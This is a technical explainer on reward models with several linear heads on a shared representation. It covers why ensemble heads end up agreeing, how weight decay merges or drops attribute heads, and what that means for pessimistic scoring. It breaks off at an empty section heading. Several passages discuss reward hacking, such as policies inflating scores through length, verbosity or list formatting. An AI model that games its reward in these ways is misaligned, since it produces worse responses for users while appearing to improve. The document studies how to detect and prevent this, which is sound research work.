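# How reward heads on a shared representation fail: identical heads, unlearned heads and correlated scores

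## Reward models with several heads on one shared representation

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers train it on judgements by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, or to select among the policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores. In best-of-n sampling, the policy drafts n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the policy. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, for example, either method will tend to favour long answers, and the scores rise while the responses get worse. This is usually called reward hacking.

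Most reward models start out as language models. The language model, or backbone, turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, often a few thousand of them. This is usually the hidden state at the last token, because a causal language model can draw there on all of the preceding text. A head is a small output layer that turns the vector into a score. Write x for a prompt together with a response, and h(x) for the vector. Head k then computes

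sₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

where wₖ is a weight vector of the same length as h(x), the dot is the inner product, and bₖ is a constant offset. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural propriety, has this form with a single head, which starts from random weights on top of a Qwen3 language model.

Such a head only measures how far a response lies along one direction in the space of hidden vectors, which is why *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, describes it as "a single linear functional". Larger heads may not perform much better. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a linear head averaged 64.0% across six benchmarks, and the best of the small neural networks tried in its place averaged 64.8%. Most of the computation happens in the backbone. When several heads read the same h(x), that vector is their shared representation, and none of them can use information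 that it lacks.

### Why a reward model has more than one head

One reason to give a reward model several heads is to score several attributes separately. HelpSteer, a dataset that *ORBIT* (2026) describes and uses, has 37,120 prompt–response pairs with human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can have one head for each of these attributes. Its users can then see why a response scored well, and can change the weight of an attribute without retraining the model.

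The other reason is to measure uncertainty. Here all the heads learn the same preference, and their disagreement over a response suggests that its score is unreliable. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, takes the mean of the heads as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The idea comes from ensembles of complete reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the disagreement either by giving the policy the lowest score in the ensemble or by subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance. Training and running several complete models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced it by putting several heads on one backbone.

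Extra heads are useful only if they carry different information. Two attribute scores that always rise and fall together give the user no more information than one, and an ensemble's uncertainty estimate is low even when all its members make the same mistake.

Suppose a reward model has two heads, correctness (head 1) and clarity (head 2), and people have rated every training response on both. The ratings are standardised, so each set of labels, y₁ and y₂, has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the label correlation, meaning the correlation between y₁ and y₂ over these responses, is 0.8. This value is assumed for illustration, but a positive correlation is plausible because people who know the answer often explain it well.

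Because the two labels are correlated, their sum y₁ + y₂ has variance 3.6 while their difference y₁ − y₂ has variance 0.4, so they share 90% of their variation and differ in only 10%. Having two heads is useful only because of that 10%. It comes from responses such as a muddled but accurate account of why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, or a clear account that claims the metal really is colder.

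### The training losses

Two kinds of judgement are in common use, and each has its own loss. If the data are ratings, the standard choice is squared error:

Lₖ = average of (sₖ(x) − yₖ)²

If the data are comparisons, each example has a preferred response x⁺ and a rejected response x⁻ to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers x⁺ to σ(sₖ(x⁺) − sₖ(x⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

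Lₖ = average of −log σ(sₖ(x⁺) − sₖ(x⁻))

Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, so the offset bₖ cancels. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward for this reason. The offset matters in an ensemble because two heads could rank every pair of responses identically but give scores ten points apart, and the standard deviation of their scores would then wrongly indicate disagreement. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that keeps each head's scores centred near zero.

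With several heads, training minimises a weighted sum:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_K L_K

The developer usually sets the weights λₖ, and different heads can use different kinds of loss. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and a weighted overall score. It put weight 1 − λ on a Bradley–Terry loss for the overall score and λ on the squared error of all three scores. *ReAlign* (2026), which ranks lists of items, instead learns the weights during training. It replaces each Lₖ with e^(−sₖ)Lₖ + sₖ/2, where sₖ is a trainable number rather than a score in this formula only. For a given Lₖ, the sₖ that minimizes this expression gives a weight of 1/(2Lₖ). A head that fits its labels badly therefore gets less weight, which is sensible if the labels are noisy but less so if the head needs more training.

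*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SMORM, a reward model with one linear head for overall preference, trained on comparisons, and a set of linear heads for attributes, trained on ratings. All the heads take the final hidden state of the same language model as input, and the two kinds of loss have equal weight by default. The comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets, which is convenient because comparisons are plentiful, while HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset used in the paper, has only about 20,000 examples.

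Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's attribute heads to score responses from a policy they had trained against an ordinary single-head reward model. Scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This is a useful finding about reward hacking, but it depends on the heads measuring what their names indicate.

### Low-rank adapters

Training every weight of a large backbone takes a lot of memory, so many developers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the standard form. The original weight matrix W, with d rows and d columns, stays fixed, and the model uses

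W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than d. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the adapter rank. It is the largest rank that the update BA can have, which means that the update can alter the output of W along at most r independent directions. *You Only Judge Once* used rank 64 in its tests. For a matrix with d = 4,096, that comes to about 524,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. If several heads share the backbone they also share the adapter, and so they share those r directions (how much this limits them is a matter for the theory of adapter rank). *RewardUQ* also tests ensembles in which every member has an adapter of its own, but then each head reads a different vector and the representation is no longer shared.

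### Frozen and trained backbones

A backbone is frozen if training adjusts only the heads and leaves h(x) unchanged. It is trained if h(x) changes, whether training updates all of the weights or only an adapter. By this definition, a model with an adapter has a trained backbone even though its base weights are frozen.

Consider the frozen case first, and assume that the heads have no parameters in common. For correctness and clarity the joint loss is

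L = λ₁ · average of (w₁ · h(x) + b₁ − y₁)² + λ₂ · average of (w₂ · h(x) + b₂ − y₂)²

The correctness term contains w₁ and b₁, the clarity term contains w₂ and b₂, and h(x) is a fixed input to both. Minimising the sum is therefore the same as running two separate regressions. One can write the solution down, as Zhang and colleagues do in the course of a proof. Append a constant 1 to h(x) to take care of the offset, let C be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ, and let cₖ be the average of h(x)yₖ. If C is invertible, then

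wₖ = C⁻¹cₖ

The formula for w₁ contains neither the clarity labels nor the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The Bradley–Terry loss gives no such formula, but the heads are still independent for the same reason. So if a head on a frozen backbone fails, the cause must be its own labels, its own optimisation or the fixed features, not the other heads, unless the loss includes a term that compares the heads with each other.

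None of this makes the scores independent. Separate regressions on correlated labels and common features will generally give correlated scores.

With a trained backbone the separation breaks down. Let eₖ = sₖ(x) − yₖ be the error of head k on one response. The joint loss on that response falls fastest if h(x) moves in the direction

−(λ₁e₁w₁ + λ₂e₂w₂)

and the backbone's weights change so as to bring about some approximation of that move. Both heads then read the new vector. The correctness labels have thereby changed the input to the clarity head, and a head with a larger weight or larger errors has more influence on the result. If w₁ and w₂ point the same way while the errors have opposite signs, the two contributions partly cancel, and the backbone learns little from exactly those responses that separate the attributes. Such responses are also a minority. Early in training, when the scores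 are still near zero, each error is roughly the label with its sign reversed, and two normally distributed labels with a correlation of 0.8 have the same sign on about 80% of responses.

This influence can help. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues found that attribute heads trained alone on HelpSteer2 scored 66.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Training a preference head alongside them on 40,000 comparisons raised their score to 79.9, with no additional ratings. On a frozen backbone, the best solution for the attribute heads would have been the same with or without the preference head. On the subset of difficult chat questions, however, the attribute heads scored lower with joint training in two of the four settings reported. The results also depended on the loss weights. With a weight of 0.01 on the ratings, the attribute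 heads did slightly worse than when trained alone, and with a weight of 10, the preference head fell slightly below its own baseline.

Freezing the backbone would avoid all such interference, but it often lowers accuracy. In a single-head comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a head on a frozen backbone reached 63.9% on held-out preferences with 40,000 training examples and 63.8% with 400,000. Training the backbone as well raised these figures to 68.8% and 72.1%. The frozen model did not improve with ten times the data, which suggests that its features limited its accuracy. The gap was smaller in *IntelliAsk*, where Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) scored reviewers' questions for effort, evidence and grounding. Average accuracy was 72% with a frozen backbone and 73% with a trained one. However, their heads were small transformers, which can do some of the processing that a linear head must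 leave to the backbone. In *RewardUQ*, methods with a frozen backbone did well when the backbone came from an existing reward model and poorly when it was a general-purpose language model.

Some ensembles freeze the shared layers, and others train them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on frozen layers of Gemma-2B, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, or 2,048 per head. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) put twenty linear heads on a Llama model with one billion parameters and updated all sixteen of its layers. Only in the Llama model could one head's errors change the representation that the other heads use.

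### Three ways for the heads to fail

In the example of correctness and clarity, three things can go wrong:

- **Identical heads:** the two heads give the same scores up to scale and offset, although one should measure correctness and the other clarity.
- **An unlearned head:** the scores of one head, say clarity, carry almost no information about its own attribute.
- **Correlated readouts:** the two heads are not identical, but their scores correlate more strongly than the labels do, at 0.95 for instance, because both rely on a common feature such as general polish.

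A high correlation between heads is not in itself a sign of failure and needs to be compared with the correlation between their labels. If both heads predicted their labels perfectly, their scores would correlate at 0.8, just as the labels do.

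## Why heads trained on the same labels end up agreeing

Suppose three heads on one backbone form an uncertainty ensemble and all learn correctness from the same labels. Agreement on ordinary responses is a good sign, but the ensemble is only useful if the heads disagree on responses they are likely to get wrong, such as unusual ones that the training data did not cover. Often they agree on those too, and for linear heads one can show why.

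### One optimum on a frozen backbone

With a frozen backbone, each comparison reduces to a fixed vector d = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻), and the Bradley–Terry loss of a head with weights w is the average of −log σ(w · d). A loss is convex if it curves upwards or stays straight in every direction, so that it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, measures the curvature. For this loss it is

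H = average of σ′(w · d) ddᵀ

where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) is always positive. The curvature in a direction v is the average of σ′(w · d)(v · d)², which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex.

A convex loss can still have more than one minimum. If no comparison in the training data has a component along some direction, the loss is flat in that direction and each head keeps its random starting value there. A penalty (α/2)‖w‖² adds α to the curvature in every direction, so the loss has exactly one minimum. Heads with different starting weights then all reach the same w if training runs for long enough, and they give the same score to every response, including responses unlike any in the training data. The same holds for heads trained with squared error.

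The argument does not apply to heads with hidden layers, because their losses are not convex. These heads can converge to different functions even though they take the same features as input.

### The same features and errors on a trained backbone

If training also changes the backbone, the loss is no longer convex in all the weights together, but the heads still move towards each other. Take two heads with squared error and equal loss weights, and let δ = w₁ − w₂. As before, append a constant 1 to h(x) for the offset and let C be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ. A gradient step of size η changes the weights of head k by −2η times the average of eₖh(x). The heads have the same label, so it cancels from the difference between their errors, and e₁ − e₂ = δ · h(x). After the step, the difference between the heads is therefore

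δ_new = δ − 2ηCδ

The labels do not appear in this equation, and for small steps δ cannot grow. Changes to the backbone alter C, and so how fast δ shrinks, but they do not add to δ. The Bradley–Terry loss leads to a similar result. The equation assumes plain gradient descent with the same batches for both heads. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, will follow it only roughly.

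How much difference remains depends on the direction. Let μ be the eigenvalue of C in some direction, which is large if responses vary a lot along it. Each step multiplies the difference in that direction by 1 − 2ημ. If 2ημ is 0.01, less than 0.01% of the initial difference remains after 1,000 steps. If it is 0.0001, about 90% remains. A lightly trained ensemble can therefore disagree usefully, because the remaining differences lie in directions that the data barely constrain. But longer training or an L2 penalty will remove these differences.

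Updates to the backbone do not help the heads diverge. When both heads make the same error e, the loss falls fastest if h(x) moves along −e(w₁ + w₂). If w₁ and w₂ have the same length, this move changes both scores by the same amount, even if the vectors point in different directions. Whatever the backbone learns from the labels, including spurious patterns, then affects both scores equally.

### What happens to pessimistic scoring

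The minimum and the variance penalty both give a response a lower reward when the reward model is uncertain about it, an approach that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism.

Suppose a best-of-n system must choose between the two accounts of the metal spoon, and three heads score each account for correctness. The numbers below are invented, and the variance penalty has a weight of 1.

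| Heads | Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Accurate but muddled | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Diverse | Clear but wrong | 0.3, 1.5, 2.4 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Agreeing | Accurate but muddled | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreeing | Clear but wrong | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

When the heads are diverse, the mean selects the wrong account, while both pessimistic rules select the accurate one. All three rules select the wrong account if the heads agree, because each rule then gives the score of a single head. A constant offset between the heads would leave the ranking unchanged, since the minimum would always come from the same head and the variance would be the same for every response.

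Partial agreement weakens the ensemble by degrees. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat the error of each ensemble member as a shared part plus a part of its own. Averaging J members divides the variance of the separate parts by J but leaves the shared part untouched. If all members have the same error variance and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the ensemble is worth

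J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. For 20 heads with ρ = 0.9, this comes to 1.1. Adding more heads hardly helps, because J_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Disagreement between members depends only on the separate parts of their errors, so it gives no information about the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same is true of any statistic computed from the members' scores alone. If the true quality of some responses were lower by some amount, and every member's error were higher by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error requires labels or another measure of quality from outside the ensemble, or further assumptions.

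### Evidence from 2026

The same paper tests real evaluators. These are separate models, so they probably share less than heads on one backbone would. An ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5. The true effective size may have been somewhat higher, because the paper measures errors against another learned model and shows that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all members.

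In a further test, Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, and choosing by the minimum or with an uncertainty penalty gave one on 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The mean's share of correct choices was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for a single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to detect a difference between the rules.

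*RewardUQ* is closer to the case of heads on one backbone. It compared 20 heads on a frozen backbone, each a network with two layers of 128 units, with an ensemble of eight members, each with a rank-16 adapter. The comparison used a ranking score that rose with confident correct predictions on RewardBench and fell with confident wrong ones. Neither design scored higher in every case. Which one did better depended on the training data and on the size and origin of the backbone.

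The method that did best in most settings had only one linear head. It takes advantage of the fact that the regularised loss has a single minimum, and estimates the uncertainty from the curvature around it:

u(x) = √(h(x)ᵀH⁻¹h(x))

Here H is the Hessian of the regularised loss, summed over the comparisons, though *RewardUQ* leaves out the σ′ weights to save computation. The uncertainty is high if h(x) points in a direction along which the training comparisons varied little. An ensemble of linear heads would give roughly the same result if training stopped early, but this method does not rely on that. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, the method did worse than the 20 heads. *RewardUQ* did not train policies against any of these models, so its results do not show which method best prevents reward hacking.

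### Earlier experiments

Gleave and Irving (2022) reported the first negative result, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They started each ensemble member as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons between summaries. They used the ensemble's disagreement to choose up to 4,096 of 92,858 comparisons to label, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

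To find out why, Gleave and Irving generated labels with a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly, and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed more where its predictions were more wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

Every member in this experiment had its own full network, though *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* mistakenly describes them as linear heads on the same backbone. If members with separate networks are too similar, heads that share all their layers are likely to be even more similar.

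*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a more favourable conclusion using ensembles of complete reward models. It used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and defined overoptimisation as a fall in the gold score while the ensemble's score rose. With best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance among its scores led to no overoptimisation, but using the mean score did when 25% of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

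Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much shared pretraining mattered. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on every task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data like the training data. They differed much more in which of 16 summaries they scored highest. At the largest size, three billion parameters, two reward models from the same pretraining run gave the highest score to the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two from different runs.

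Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean score of five reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary sample from the policy in 90.0% of cases when the five models had different pretraining seeds, and in 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. A single reward model reached 85.3%. All three figures may be inflated because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, but a separate language model used as judge also favoured the ensemble with different pretraining seeds on this task.

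In 2024 two groups tested ensembles that need less compute. One of the papers, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on a trained backbone with 1.3 billion parameters and used their minimum as the reward. A gold model with 6.7 billion parameters scored policies trained this way about as high as policies trained with three complete reward models, and their scores avoided the decline seen with a single complete model. The paper does not report how far the heads agreed, so it is unclear whether disagreement between them was responsible.

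Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three kinds of ensemble: three linear heads on a trained Llama model with seven billion parameters, three members with separate adapters, and three complete reward models. All three ensembles beat a single reward model in best-of-n sampling, where complete models and adapters did best. In reinforcement learning, where three complete models took too much memory, adapters beat linear heads. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the policies scored 4.35 ± 0.12 with adapters and 4.20 ± 0.10 with linear heads, though those ranges overlap. The adapter ensemble also had a different training schedule, with one dataset for the shared backbone and another for the adapters and heads, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

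### Where the results conflict

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that ensembles could eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they could not. The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. If a gold model both labels the training data and scores the result, any bias in its preferences counts as correct. The remaining errors come from limited data and random label noise, and are the ones most likely to differ between ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences, and also allowed the policy to move further from its starting point.

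Results for the minimum also vary between experiments. It worked well in the two studies that used a gold model and noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was the best or nearly the best rule in most settings, though more conservative rules did slightly better with small models on summaries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found little difference between the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Label noise may explain part of this variation, because it gives some members large errors that the others don't share. The rules would also differ little if the members mostly agreed, although none of these comparisons proves that this was the reason.

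Three linear heads matched a full ensemble in one 2024 paper and fell behind it in the other, which is harder to explain. The papers used different model sizes, aggregation rules and policy optimisation methods. Training time also differed. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, the heads trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and each complete model trained for three. One epoch preserves more of the heads' initial differences, but this cannot fully explain the results, because a full ensemble trained for one epoch failed to prevent overoptimisation. Complete models should differ at least as much as heads do after the same amount of training, so something other than disagreement probably contributed.

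Gleave and Irving's negative result is compatible with the later gains. They tested whether disagreement predicts error, whereas most of the later experiments tested whether an ensemble's combined score leads to better outputs. Averaging can improve the score even if disagreement predicts its errors poorly.

### Ways to keep ensemble members different

One remedy that takes little extra compute is to penalize each head's squared distance from its own random starting weights, as *RewardUQ* does. For linear heads with squared error, adding α‖w − w⁰‖² to the loss, where w⁰ is the starting value, leaves a fraction α/(μ + α) of the initial difference between two heads. With α = 0.1, 9% remains in a direction where μ = 1, and 99% where μ = 0.001. These differences remain however long the heads train, unlike those left by early stopping. But the heads still share any gaps in the representation.

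Another option is to give each member a different subset of the data, usually by resampling it at random. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models trained this way, based on Qwen3-1.7B. Each member then has its own loss and optimum. The differences between members reflect sampling error, so they shrink to about a quarter of their size with sixteen times as much data. Each member also learns from fewer distinct examples. Gleave and Irving randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member. Disagreement then tended to track error slightly better, but the improvement was not significant.

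Resampling has another weakness if the heads share a trained backbone, because a comparison left out of one head's training set still changes the representation through any other head that trains on it. If a random half of the data is left out for each of three heads, the backbone still learns from seven-eighths of it.

Separate adapters avoid this, because each head then reads a different vector. They need little extra memory. Their main drawback is the extra computation when scoring responses, since k adapters need k passes through the backbone, while several heads on a shared representation need only one. Separate adapters also do not guarantee diversity, since every member starts from the same pretrained weights. Some developers therefore add a decorrelating objective, such as a term that rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the members' concatenated adapter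 matrices.

Different pretraining seeds gave the most diversity in these experiments, but heads on a single backbone can't use them because each seed requires a separate pretrained model. Varying the seed also left some shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data, so the labels did not obviously favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all five models extrapolated in the same wrong way far from the training data.

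## How regularised training merges or drops heads with different labels

Correctness and clarity have different labels, so their heads have different optima on a frozen backbone. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. When the backbone is trained too, this penalty can shrink or remove the difference between two heads even though their labels differ. It can also leave one head giving the same score to every response.

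In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) analyse a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. They call the pattern it predicts neural regression collapse. Their equations apply to any linear heads trained with squared error on a shared representation, although the paper is about robots, cars and faces. All three failures appear in those equations.

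### A model with freely chosen features

The model leaves out the backbone. Training can choose any vector h(x) for each training example, on the reasoning that a large enough network can map its training inputs to almost any set of vectors. This gives the model its name, the unconstrained feature model. With two heads, the loss is

L = ½ · average of (e₁² + e₂²) + (α/2)(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²) + (β/2) · average of ‖h(x)‖²

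where eₖ is again the error of head k. The α term penalises the heads' weights. The β term penalises the features, as a stand-in for weight decay on the backbone. Doubling every h(x) and halving every wₖ would leave the scores unchanged, so training can trade one penalty against the other, and the best scores depend only on the product c = αβ.

They also depend on the covariance matrix of the labels, Σ. For correctness and clarity, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its unit eigenvectors correspond to the sum of the two labels, (y₁ + y₂)/√2, and their difference, (y₁ − y₂)/√2. The eigenvalues are the variances of these two quantities, 1.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference.

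### The theorem

Let W be the matrix with rows w₁ and w₂, so that WWᵀ holds the inner products between the heads' weight vectors. If c is smaller than every eigenvalue of Σ, then at any minimum of the loss

WWᵀ = √(β/α) · (Σ^(1/2) − √c I)

Here Σ^(1/2) has the same eigenvectors as Σ but the square roots of its eigenvalues, and I is the identity matrix. The vectors h(x) of the training examples all lie in the span of w₁ and w₂. A backbone that outputs 4,096 numbers would then use only two dimensions, or K dimensions for K heads.

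This is a corollary of the paper's Theorem 4.1, which also covers larger values of c. Any direction of Σ with an eigenvalue below c disappears from both the weights and the features. If c exceeds every eigenvalue, the weights and features are zero, and each head outputs the average of its labels. The theorem also shows that there are no other local minima, because all other stationary points are saddle points, where the loss falls in some direction.

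### Why weak directions disappear

A short calculation gives the same threshold. Take one direction in the space of labels, such as the difference between correctness and clarity, and let v be the variance of the labels along it. Suppose the scores along this direction are perfectly correlated with the labels but have standard deviation p. The error then contributes ½(√v − p)² to the loss.

Producing these scores needs a weight of some length a and a feature with standard deviation p/a. Together they add a penalty of

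αa²/2 + βp²/(2a²)

The best choice of a reduces this to √c · p. What remains is to choose p so as to minimise

½(√v − p)² + √c · p

The minimum is at p = √v − √c if v is larger than c, and at p = 0 otherwise. Starting from p = 0, a small increase in p lowers the error term at a rate of √v and raises the penalty at a rate of √c. If √v is smaller than √c, learning the direction raises the penalty more than it lowers the error.

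All the surviving directions lose the same amount of standard deviation, √c, so the weak ones lose a larger share of theirs. (In its main text, the paper handles dropped directions by setting columns of a matrix to zero, which is correct only for uncorrelated labels. The proof in its appendix has the general form and agrees with the calculation above.)

### Correctness and clarity merge

For the two attributes, Σ^(1/2) has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.447 off the diagonal. As c tends to 0, the cosine between w₁ and w₂ tends to 0.447/0.894 = 0.5. In this limit the scores match the labels, so they correlate at 0.8. The cosine is lower than the correlation because the features vary more along the sum than along the difference.

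Increasing c lowers only the diagonal of WWᵀ. At c = 0.04, √c is 0.2 and the cosine rises to 0.447/0.694 = 0.64. The standard deviation of the scores falls from 1.342 to 1.142 along the sum and from 0.447 to 0.247 along the difference. These correspond to variances of 1.303 and 0.061, so the correlation between the two heads' scores is

(1.303 − 0.061) / (1.303 + 0.061) = 0.91

At c = 0.2, √c is 0.447. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ now equal the off-diagonal entries, so the cosine between the two heads' weight vectors is 1, and both heads output (y₁ + y₂)/3.

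| c | Cosine between weight vectors | Correlation between scores | Correlation of each head with its own labels | Squared error per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

In the middle rows the two heads' scores are correlated, and in the last row the heads are identical. The same penalty causes both failures, which differ only in degree. For c between 0.2 and 1.8, the heads stay identical while their common score shrinks, and above 1.8 both heads give a constant score.

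A developer would not notice the problem from the fourth column, because each head correlates at 0.95 with its own labels on the training data even when the heads are identical. They would not notice it from the errors either, because the two heads' errors are uncorrelated for c up to 0.2, including at c = 0.2, where the scores are the same.

Suppose the accurate but muddled account of the metal spoon has standardised ratings of 1 for correctness and −1 for clarity, and the clear but wrong account has −1 for correctness and 1 for clarity. At c = 0.04, the correctness head scores them 0.55 and −0.55. At c = 0.2, both heads score both accounts 0. Replacing the heads would not help, because h(x) now varies along only one direction and no longer contains the difference between the accounts.

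### A head that outputs a constant

The same model leaves a head unlearned if one attribute's labels vary little. Suppose correctness and clarity labels are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, perhaps because raters gave almost every response the same mark for clarity. If c = 0.05, then √c is about 0.224. The correctness scores keep a standard deviation of 1 − 0.224 = 0.776. Because 0.2 is less than 0.224, the clarity head's weights are zero and it gives every response the average clarity rating.

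A head can fail to learn for other reasons, but the developer can easily fix this one by standardising both sets of labels. Both variances are then 1, and training keeps both heads for any c below 1. Standardising doesn't change the correlated example, because its labels already have variance 1.

### Whitened labels and separate models

Whitening gives the labels variance 1, as standardising does, and also makes them uncorrelated. It replaces each label vector y with Σ^(−1/2)(y − ȳ), where ȳ is the average label vector. After training, the developer multiplies the predictions by Σ^(1/2) and adds ȳ to return them to the original scale. Andriopoulos, Basnet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural Multivariate Regression* that, in the unconstrained feature model, whitening lowers training error if c is small and the labels' average variance is below 1, and raises it if the average variance is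 above 1. Results on three robotics datasets and one driving dataset agreed with this.

Whitening correctness and clarity would give all directions an eigenvalue of 1, so by the same equations all would lose the same fraction of their standard deviation. Once returned to the original scale, the scores would be 1 − √c times the labels and would correlate at 0.8 for any c below 1. The training error would be the same as without whitening for c up to 0.2. However, whitening triples the scale of the difference relative to the sum, so if much of the difference comes from careless rating, the heads will learn that noise too.

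Separate models also preserve the correlation of 0.8 in theory, because each has only one label to fit. But the 2025 paper proves that, with the same c, a shared model never has a higher total training error than separate models for each target. At c = 0.5, separate models for correctness and clarity would have a total squared error of 1.0, while a shared model would have 0.7, even though its heads are identical. The shared model fits better because both heads can use the one feature that regularised training keeps. In the paper's experiments, the shared model had the lower training error at every weight decay tried. A developer who compares the two designs by training loss could therefore choose the one whose heads have merged.

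### Evidence from robots, driving and faces

Andriopoulos and colleagues tested the theory on six datasets. Three came from simulated robots, with joint torques as the targets. Two came from a driving simulator, one with speed as the only target and one with speed and steering angle. The sixth contained photographs of faces labelled with age. They trained small multilayer networks on the robot data and standard image networks on the rest.

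The paper measured how far the features lay outside a space with as many dimensions as there were targets, how far they lay outside the span of the weight vectors, and how far WWᵀ was from its predicted form. The first two measures fell towards zero during training in all six datasets. The third, which needs at least two targets, also fell towards zero in the four datasets where it applied.

These four are weak evidence about heads like correctness and clarity, because the strongest correlation between any two targets was only −0.24. The formula for WWᵀ also replaced c with a constant fitted to the final weights. A second, stricter set of experiments penalised the features directly, as the model does, and used the actual value of c. Andriopoulos and colleagues report that the theory predicted these results well too.

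Without weight decay there was no clear collapse, but a small amount was enough to cause one. According to an appendix, the features collapsed slightly even without weight decay, because gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. In theory, the change at zero is abrupt. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the cosine between the two weight vectors approaches 0.5. With no penalty, any two weight vectors not on the same line are optimal, so the cosine can take any value strictly between −1 and 1. The scores still correlate at 0.8 because they reproduce the labels.

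Testing whether real networks lose directions altogether requires stronger weight decay. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a feature vector within the possibly curved set of all feature vectors. For a robot with two targets and another with three, strongly collapsed features lay along a single curve. For a robot with six targets, the features had a dimension of 3.6, while the labels had 5.3. Models that had lost dimensions in this way consistently had high test error. On one dataset, raising the weight decay by 0.0002 was enough to cause the change.

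However, heads whose inputs lie on a single curve need not be identical. If the curve bends, two linear heads can give scores that depend on each other without being proportional. The 2025 experiments are therefore better evidence that the representation loses dimensions than that heads merge completely. They also show that setting weight decay to zero does not always prevent collapse, since dropout and additional layers caused it with little or no weight decay.

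### Collapse in deeper layers

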